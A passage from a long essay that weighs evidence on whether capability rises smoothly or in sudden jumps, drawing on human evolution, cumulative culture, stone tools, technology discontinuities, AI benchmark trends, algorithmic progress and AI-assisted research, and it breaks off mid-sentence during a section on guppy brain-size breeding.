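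The study gives better evidence on whether selection pressure stays constant, as the hominid variation argument requires. Among the clearest cases, a typical variant had an advantage or disadvantage of just under 1% per generation. If so many variants had been under selection this strong for tens of thousands of years, human populations would now differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at only a few. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the strength of selection must have changed over time, perhaps partly because farming and city life brought new conditions. In some cases selection reversed direction. For example, one variant that makes people more vulnerable to tuberculosis became more common until about 3,000 years ago and has become rarer since.

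This supports Christiano's general premise that what selection favours can change quickly, but it doesn't show that selection turned towards intelligence when hominin brains began to grow. Whalen, in *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, quotes the team as calling the time from 1 to 2 million years ago the most important period in human evolution. We have skulls and stone tools from that period, but no genomes in which to measure selection.

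## How much of the rise came from culture rather than from individual brains?

No one person could have invented farming, medicine or engineering. They depend on *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and skill that build up as each generation learns from the last and adds to it. If culture accounts for most of the gap between humans and other apes, the gap is better evidence of what communities know than of the landscape of individual minds.

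Suppose people can do 1,000 times as much as chimpanzees, on some scale, but a person who had learned nothing from others could do only 5 times as much. Accumulated knowledge then accounts for a factor of 200, and evolution only had to improve individual brains fivefold. The hominid variation argument depends on a large gap between individual minds, but a fivefold improvement over six million years is not very puzzling.

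Culture depends on brains, so their contributions can't be fully separated. A chimpanzee that grows up among people doesn't learn algebra, so something about human brains must let us absorb what others know. But a small improvement in the ability to copy others might have been enough for knowledge to start accumulating. That would be a threshold effect even if individual ability improved gradually throughout.

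### Children and apes on the same tests

One way to separate the effects of brains and culture is to test children too young to have absorbed much culture. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Each did 16 tasks, taking three to five hours in total. In the physical tasks they tracked hidden food, judged amounts and used tools. In the social tasks they copied solutions, interpreted gestures and worked out what someone was trying to do.

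| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

If humans simply had better general-purpose brains, the children should have led on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these to acquire most of their other abilities. They also mention that people may instead be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children did better than the apes on some physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the food.

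The equal scores on physical tasks are less striking than they look. On about 90% of those tasks, a subject could succeed by guessing, which tends to bring scores closer together. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. Human adults would do far better, but the experiment can't show how much of that improvement comes from culture and how much from the brain maturing.

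The social gap has attracted more criticism. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list this experiment among nine in which the apes and children differed in much more than species. The researchers tested the apes in cages and the children outside them, recruited the two groups differently, did not match their ages, and did not follow identical procedures. The children had also spent their lives among people who point at things, but few of the apes had. In an older experiment on pointing, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that upbringing matters.

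Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They found that the children were shyer than the apes in a separate test, and that an ape's boldness did not predict its social score. These results make it less likely that the apes did badly out of fear, but they don't address the apes' upbringing.

These criticisms don't strengthen the case for a cliff in individual reasoning. If the cages held the chimpanzees back, their physical skills are better than their scores in the table indicate. And if upbringing explains part of the social gap, genes explain less of it.

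Upbringing may itself depend on a fairly simple biological difference. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) describes a hypothesis by Kliesch about the first year of life. Young chimpanzees can soon move around and explore alone. Human babies are curious long before they can move well, so they spend months watching their caregivers, which may give them a lasting tendency to learn from others. If Kliesch is right, slower motor development could have changed what our ancestors learned without first making them better at reasoning.

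The tests may also be too crude to show how apes differ from one another, or from our ancestors. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. The monkeys scored much like the apes, although their brains are smaller and their line split from ours more than 20 million years ago. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use, and on none of the social tasks. This could mean that social skill rose unusually fast in the human line. But Schmitt and colleagues warn that the tasks were designed around human skills, so they may underestimate both what other animals can do and how much they differ from one another.

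### A threshold in copying

Ngo used the accuracy of copying to explain why culture might be of little use to other animals. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out as soon as someone gets it wrong. The expected number of people in the chain, including the inventor, is:

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the expected length from 10 people to 20, and raising it to 0.99 gives 100. Each time the error rate halves, the skill lasts twice as long. The curve gets very steep as *p* approaches 1, but it is smooth.

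A longer chain preserves a skill without improving it. For knowledge to accumulate, people have to add to it faster than they lose it. Suppose each generation keeps a share *p* of its skills and invents new ones by improving or combining the old ones. If *c* is the number of new skills per existing skill, then:

skills in the next generation = (*p* + *c*) × skills in this generation

With *c* at 0.07, knowledge shrinks if *p* is below 0.93 and grows if it is above. Here is what happens to a community that starts with 100 skills, if nothing else limits their number:

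| Copying accuracy (*p*) | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected length of a chain | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Skills after 1 generation | 97 | 99.5 | 102 |
| Skills after 500 generations | 0 | 8 | about 2 million |

The communities are almost the same after one generation, but after 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, one has lost all its knowledge and another has an enormous amount. The people in the successful community are no better at inventing and only slightly better at copying, but that small difference compounds over the generations, as in Yudkowsky's reactor.

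*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) reports a similar threshold in a more detailed simulation. Each simulated group began with two simple skills. At each of 5,000 steps, it invented a simple skill from scratch, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. Less useful skills were more likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland varied how often each event happened and used a lower rate of loss to represent more accurate copying, since badly copied skills don't last.

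When more than half of the steps were losses, groups sometimes had no culture left. At exactly half, a little culture accumulated. When losses fell to 40% of the steps, the number, complexity and usefulness of skills rose sharply. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for the rate of combining skills. The rate of inventing skills from scratch made no significant difference.

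The threshold is one half largely because of how the model works. Each step adds or removes one skill, so with a loss rate of *r* the number of skills changes by 1 − 2*r* per step on average. At a loss rate of 0.6, the number keeps drifting back towards zero. At 0.4, the group gains an average of one skill every five steps, or about 1,000 over the whole simulation. The threshold is therefore not an estimate for any real species. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the rates varied independently, and the loss rate was still the most important.

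A reader of Ngo's post objected that some skills are harder to copy than others, as building a house is harder to learn than catching a fish. Each skill may have its own threshold, so the number of skills a species can pass on rises gradually as it gets better at copying. Ngo thought this was a good point, but replied that accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others. For example, if building a boat requires ten separate skills and a learner has a 90% chance of acquiring each, the chance of acquiring all ten is 35%. If the chance for each skill is 95%, the chance of acquiring all ten is 60%. Prerequisites therefore make the rise steeper, but it is still smooth.

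The first steps towards culture may also have brought no benefit. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which brains and social learning evolve together. Large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeded 85%, provided most individuals already learned from others. When most learned alone, which is a more plausible starting point, accuracy had to be close to 100%. Such a population had to cross a fitness valley, where a little more social learning left individuals worse off. The simulation was designed to make conditions hard for social learning, so the figures may exaggerate the difficulty. But the valley fits Christiano's view that selection did little to favour culture until other conditions had changed.

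Laboratory experiments provide evidence that copying matters. In some, each participant makes a paper aeroplane, a basket or a hand-axe and passes on what they have learned to the next. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk to one another, and when groups are larger or partly connected. Improvements can accumulate even if nobody understands why the design works, as long as people copy the successful versions, so the quality of a design doesn't reliably show how well its makers could reason.

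Lewis and Laland noted in 2012 that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy, or how accurate different kinds of social learning are. Their model shows that a modest improvement in accuracy could have been enough, but without those measurements we can't tell whether the improvement in our ancestors was modest.

### What stone tools show

Stone tools can help date the start of cumulative culture because they survive for millions of years and archaeologists can work out how people made them. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps, or procedural units, needed to make different tools. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years ago* reports that their sample included 62 manufacturing sequences from 57 sites.

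To estimate what individuals could manage without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault looked at tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, stone flaking by inexperienced people, and flaking at random. The ranges below come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and ScienceAlert:

| | Procedural units |
|---|---|
| Without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
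| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* uses different evidence and arrives at a similar period, 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. Experiments with modern people suggest that many tools from that time are difficult or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching others. Fixing a stone point to a wooden shaft is especially hard because it requires several parts and often an adhesive.

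Complexity may have risen gradually from 7 units to 18. The table's last period covers 600,000 years, and the sample includes tools from Greenland and the Americas, which people reached only near the end of that period.

Cumulative culture could also be older than 600,000 years. Plant knowledge and most wooden tools leave no trace, and a short manufacturing sequence may still have taken generations to perfect. According to Lewis and Laland, many archaeologists think *Homo erectus* already benefited strongly from accumulated knowledge, because it hunted systematically, used fire and spread beyond Africa.

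Hominins may have passed on simple skills for a very long time before knowledge began to build up. The Oldowan is an early tradition of simple stone flakes and the cores they came from. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa and found none long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make tools. This would fit early toolmakers who copied well enough to keep simple skills but not to build on them. Hominins could also have reinvented flaking often, since a beginner can do it.

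If the date of 600,000 years ago is about right, much of the growth in brain size came before the clearest signs of cumulative culture. Brains kept growing afterwards, so we can't tell from the tools whether better brains made culture possible or culture favoured better brains, and both could easily be true.

### A gain that happens only once

Learning to share knowledge through culture might have given our ancestors a large one-time gain, of a kind Yudkowsky discusses in his 2013 report. If that gain accounts for most of the human rise, we have less reason to expect a similar one in AI, particularly in systems that developers train on what people have already written.

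The reply is that humans may be only slightly past the threshold. Culture can grow much faster than genes change, so the first species to cross might build a civilisation before natural selection had improved its abilities much further. There could then be much left to gain. In the simple model above, people who copy with an accuracy of 0.95 double their knowledge every 35 generations, and with perfect copying they would double it every 10. Computers can already copy a neural network's weights without error, though that doesn't help a network learn something new.

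The stone tools make this reply less convincing. Even 600,000 years is 24,000 generations, enough for about 27 mutations with a 3% advantage to spread one after another, and many more if they spread at the same time. If cumulative culture began that long ago, selection had plenty of time to improve copying, teaching and language before the first cities. The reply is more convincing if the threshold that mattered was more recent, such as when language became good enough to pass on complicated explanations.

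### Rising test scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries over the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries. Scores on full tests rose by about 2.8 IQ points per decade. Scores rose faster on puzzles that require little prior knowledge than on tests of vocabulary and facts.

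IQ scores rose far too fast in the twentieth century for the cause to be mainly genetic. They rose 2.8 points per decade, or 7 points per 25-year generation. By the breeder's equation, with a heritability of 0.5, a genetic rise that fast would require parents to score 14 points above their generation's average. For that to happen, roughly the top two-fifths of people would have to be the only ones having children, generation after generation. Ancient DNA suggests a genetic change of perhaps 3 or 4 points over 10,000 years, and twentieth-century scores rose that much in less than 15 years.

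Scores have since fallen in some countries. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) used military test results for Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and declined for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so the cause can't have been that some families were having more children than others. Schooling, health and the way people spend their time are more plausible causes, but the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

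More recent results also differ by type of test. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, found that scores for verbal reasoning, visual puzzles, and number and letter series fell between 2006 and 2018, while scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes generally rose in the later years. If general intelligence had changed, these scores would probably have moved together. But the participants were volunteers on a website, so part of the change may reflect who chose to take the tests.

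People's genes hardly changed over this period, so their position on the genetic landscape hardly did either, and the gains can't show whether that landscape is smooth. But they do make the historical evidence harder to interpret. Even if archaeologists proved that people's reasoning had improved greatly within a few hundred generations, we couldn't infer a cliff, because people with much the same genes can perform quite differently when they grow up in different surroundings.

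### Faster economic growth

Economic growth has sped up even more. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers, and every 6.3 years in the industrial economy. Over a 25-year generation, the hunters' economy would grow by less than a hundredth of one per cent, the farmers' by 2%, and the industrial economy sixteenfold.

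Hanson took this as weak evidence that another mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. But there have been only two transitions between his modes, which is little basis for a forecast. The early figures are also unreliable. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that estimates of population and output before modern times are often little better than guesses. Errors that large can create or hide a change in the growth rate. The same history also looks much like a single hyperbolic curve, without distinct modes.

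The industrial speed-up is much better documented than the earlier changes. It took only a few centuries, or about ten generations, so new mutations had almost no time to spread. People began to use coal, machines and scientific methods, and capital and knowledge grew faster as a result. Whatever exactly caused the change, humans clearly became able to do much more while their brains stayed almost the same.

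## Do trends in technology and AI show jumps that growing inputs do not explain?

We can learn more about the landscape from trends in technology, especially AI, than from fossils, because companies know how many researchers they employ and how many chips they buy. If progress speeds up while effort grows at its old rate, the search has probably reached a steeper part of the landscape.

Programmers compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible, and we can estimate both their gains in speed and the effort behind them. In 82 steps, training became 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4% per step. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated the effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain, or about 5,600 hours in total. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR considers the estimate very uncertain because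 it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses. Even so, it gives a rough gain per hour of effort, which we can't calculate for any hominin.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts has made the broadest survey of jumps in technology, measuring each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend an advance arrived. Its researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to book production, and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a century. Many appeared in trends so sparse or noisy that a departure means little. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to jump, so their counts are roughly an upper limit for technology in general.

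The number of jumps depends heavily on the kind of metric, as these counts from AI Impacts show:

| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| One physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

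One feature of a technology can improve suddenly because designers sacrifice other features for it. In the First World War, the German army built the Paris Gun, which could fire a shell 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile. But its shells were small, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time and nobody had thought it worth building. If so, the jump came from a change in what designers were aiming for, which is similar to Christiano's explanation of the rise of humans.

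Nuclear weapons are harder to explain in this way. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. This spending helps explain why the bomb arrived in 1945, but the size of the jump came from a new source of energy. There was no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

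Other jumps were threshold effects. Aircraft improved steadily in speed and range, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By the time two pilots did this in 1919, their aircraft was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A similar jump came when the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957, and Grace thinks someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted it.

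Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, come closest to a cliff. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic containing lanthanum that superconducted at about 30 kelvin. The next year they found a related ceramic, with yttrium instead of lanthanum, that superconducted above 90 kelvin. Increased research effort can explain why someone tried the second material so soon, but not why the change of ingredients raised the temperature so much.

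Technology does have jumps that growing inputs don't fully explain, though they are uncommon. They tend to come with lasting changes in the growth rate. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She leaves open whether jumps are rarer in trends that people work hard to improve, which matters for AI because companies work hard to improve general capability.

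### AlphaGo and chess engines

The game of Go was a neglected problem until DeepMind took it up. In their 2021 conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far AlphaGo departed from the trend.

Christiano cited a graph from before AlphaGo in which Go programs had gained about one stone of strength a year since 1980. (A stone is a unit based on the handicaps that weaker players receive.) By DeepMind's figures, an early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. A later version was about eight stones stronger than the early one.

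He then repeated the calculation in Elo points, which predict how often one player will beat another. The later version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, so the program arrived 11 years early. He subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power it used while playing, and noted that a program's games against versions of itself exaggerate differences in strength. His final guess was about ten years.

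Yudkowsky suspected that people could look back and find a unit that made AlphaGo seem predictable. From what he knew of Go, he thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. His suspicion was reasonable, since Christiano first estimated the jump at about six years of progress, then moved to ten as he refined the calculation. Ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump, so even a precise figure might not have settled how to classify it.

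Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about the cause. Christiano credited DeepMind's much greater engineering effort, while Yudkowsky credited an innovation of the kind that could also take AI past some critical point. Both explanations fit the same curve, and neither man had the figures on effort that could have shown which was better.

Chess has a better record, because a Swedish association has rated the leading programs since 1984. Yudkowsky guessed that the ratings would jump with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and again with DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress up to 2018. The largest it mentions, in about 2007, was worth four or five years. This fits Christiano's view quite well, since programmers had worked on chess continuously for decades. But the record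 ends around the time chess engines began to use neural networks to judge positions, so we can't tell from it how much difference the networks made.

AI Impacts raises a similar issue about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned several games with one method. If it was far better than any earlier system at many games, we would need to know whether anyone had been trying to build such a system. A jump in a skill that nobody had worked on is weak evidence for a cliff.

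### Broad measures of AI progress

General capability is a better test, because AI companies are clearly working on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, in nearly a straight line. The method doesn't assume steady growth, because it calculates the scores without using dates or computing power.

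Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate. In their best fit, it rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is an increase by a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of two they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

In tests on artificial data with moderate noise, the method usually detected a true doubling of speed within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely if one had happened as if none had (1 ÷ 0.38).

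METR found a similar change by a different method. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in 2025. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected recent values down by up to 20%, which is only about a month of progress at the faster rate.

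The time horizon has since become less useful. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer ones. The chart might therefore not distinguish a new model that is slightly better from one that is vastly better.

The Epoch index has not reached such a limit. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's newest released model in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since September 2024. So the index suggests that progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

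On METR's scale, the same steady progress is exponential. Ho and colleagues found that their scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well through the formula:

time horizon = *e*^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units therefore makes the time horizon 7.6 times as long.

### Why one benchmark can leap

Scores on single benchmarks have risen much more suddenly. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. On 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

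A leap like this is possible even if capability rises steadily. Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability *C* to its score on a benchmark of difficulty *D* by an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The number *α* is large if all the tasks are about equally hard, and small if they range from easy to very hard. Here is how scores change on two imaginary benchmarks as capability rises by 0.1 units at a time, which takes a little over two months at the usual rate:

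| Capability minus difficulty | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of similar difficulty (*α* = 20) | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Tasks of widely varying difficulty (*α* = 2) | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% |

The score on the first benchmark rises from 2% to 88% in about six and a half months, while the score on the second rises by only 15 percentage points. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks stays on trend because scores on different tests rise fastest at different times.

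We can undo the effect of the curve by converting each score into odds, the number of points won for every point lost, and taking the logarithm. For ARC-AGI-3 this gives −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September. The result rose by about 1.1 a month in the first period and 1.0 in the second, which is close to a straight line. But three scores are too few to establish a trend, and a small error in a raw score near zero changes its logarithm a lot.

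The line is also very steep. If general capability was rising at its usual rate, *α* would have to be about 24, which would mean the tasks are very similar in difficulty. Alternatively, developers may have improved this skill faster than others. Ho and colleagues found such differences elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predict, and worse on one that uses images.

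The software around the model also affects the score. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. The lower figure is the one to compare with earlier models.

### How much does computing power explain?

The inputs to AI have grown exponentially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. The computing power used to train models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and the total number of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading labs doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025.

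Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of extra computing power by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, since these share a training method. Each doubling of computing power added about 0.12 units of capability. Computing power growing 4.5-fold a year would therefore add about 0.25 units a year, a little under half of the yearly rise in capability.

They call the rest algorithmic progress. Their central estimate is that developers needed about six times less computing power each year to reach a given capability. But the estimate is based on only three families of models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

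This remainder contains everything computing power doesn't account for, including better data, many small improvements and any cliffs researchers may have found. A large remainder is not by itself evidence for a cliff, because growing research effort could have produced all of it on a smooth landscape.

Growing inputs may not explain the faster progress since 2024, because training compute had already been growing at much the same rate for over a decade. Ho and colleagues think the likely cause was the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This training method is a large change of design, so it could bring a large gain even if the landscape is smooth. However, the estimated acceleration came several months before reasoning models became common, and there is little public information about how much compute companies have used to train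 models since 2024. So we can't tell how much of the acceleration came from growing inputs.

### A few inventions or many small ones?

Most algorithmic progress could come from a few inventions even if the total looks smooth. An earlier study estimated that training methods for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed.

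Most single improvements saved less than half the computing power. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, far too little to explain the total historical gain. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Developers then switched to the Transformer, which can compare all the pieces at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both designs and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017.

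A second gain came when developers learned to divide computing power better between making a model larger and training it on more data. Extended to the computing power of 2023, the results give:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency multiplied by | Share of progress (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
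| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas can matter enormously. But the Transformer and reasoning models were both large changes of design, not small steps.

The switch also needn't have been a very large jump when measured in years of progress, since a 77-fold gain equals a little over four years at the earlier study's rate of 2.8-fold a year. The rest of the Transformer's advantage appeared gradually as companies bought more computing power, so the invention and computing power were what Ngo calls complements.

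The finding also means that some of the remainder in Ho and colleagues' calculation may come from old ideas becoming more valuable as computing power increases, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers keep training one modern design with ever more computing power and invent nothing new. The design's efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

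Their result extrapolates from small experiments to models that used vastly more computing power. When they made the measured difference in scaling between the LSTM and the Transformer 25% larger or smaller, the two large changes still supplied most of the gain. But they didn't test the effect of better data, and the earlier estimate is 6.5 times their total. If they are right, an invention can look modest in a small experiment but prove very important in a large one, so developers could miss it until they had tested it with a lot of computing power.

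### When AI helps to build AI

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote the code for the first Claude themselves, copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and then began to use agents that write and edit whole files. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

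AI is adding to optimisation pressure, which can steepen the curve even if the slope of the landscape stays the same. AI Impacts points out that this feedback loop isn't strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. It could still look like one to people outside the laboratory if the steps came quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

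strength of the loop = return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Effort therefore has to double whenever efficiency does to keep efficiency growing at the same pace. The third is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to the Epoch index.

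The second is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each index point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency would multiply research effort by about 1.5. This is less than the doubling needed, so progress would slow unless companies added people or chips. The loop would sustain itself at about 15% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the actual figure is rising.

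A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. With the figures above, the loop's strength is about 0.6, so each gain from outside effort leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times the original. If the strength stayed at 0.6, the total would approach 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the growth from outside effort alone. That speedup is larger than the acceleration of 2024 and requires no cliff. The loop probably doesn't explain that acceleration, though, because AI was still doing little of the research.

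These figures could easily be wrong. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about twice as high and the loop would sustain itself at 7% per point, less than their estimate for today. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than that. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the researchers who made the calculation, writing for METR (2026), call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

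The loop could also produce a short burst of progress. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the second process to 5 units, the total falls from 100 units to 55. After that, even eliminating the second process would save only another 5 units. A chart of efficiency would show a jump and then a plateau, although neither process had a cliff.

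Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI will help more with some parts of research than with others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, after the common remark that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Six AI models made only small contributions when METR gave them the NanoGPT task, starting from code that people had already improved many times.

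Acceleration could also be limited to narrow skills. AI may become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without improving as fast at work that is harder to judge. Scores on benchmarks of quickly checked work might then jump while the effect on the economy stayed modest.

A growth curve is a poor way to detect whether AI improvements have begun to amplify one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as starting when a certain number, much like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's reactor, passes 1. Small improvements can begin to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without this effect. To find out whether it is happening, laboratories would have to measure how much each new system speeds up work on the next.

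## What do experiments find when the optimisation process is controlled?

Experimenters can set the optimisation pressure instead of guessing it. If the pressure stays the same between rounds and the gain suddenly grows, the landscape has probably become steeper. Biologists can control the pressure by breeding animals, and computer scientists by training networks that differ in one chosen respect, such as size. These experiments cover only the part of the landscape near their starting point, but researchers can repeat them, unlike human evolution.

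### Breeding fish for larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size. They began with three populations of 75 breeding pairs. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then killed the parents and scored the pair on brain size relative to body size. The offspring of the highest-scoring pairs founded a large-brained line, and those of the lowest-scoring pairs founded a small-brained one. They repeated the selection in each generation, using the top and bottom fifth of the pairs according to *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, or the top and bottom quarter according to van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*.

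The lines quickly grew apart. The figures for the fifth generation come from Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, and the others from van der Bijl and colleagues:

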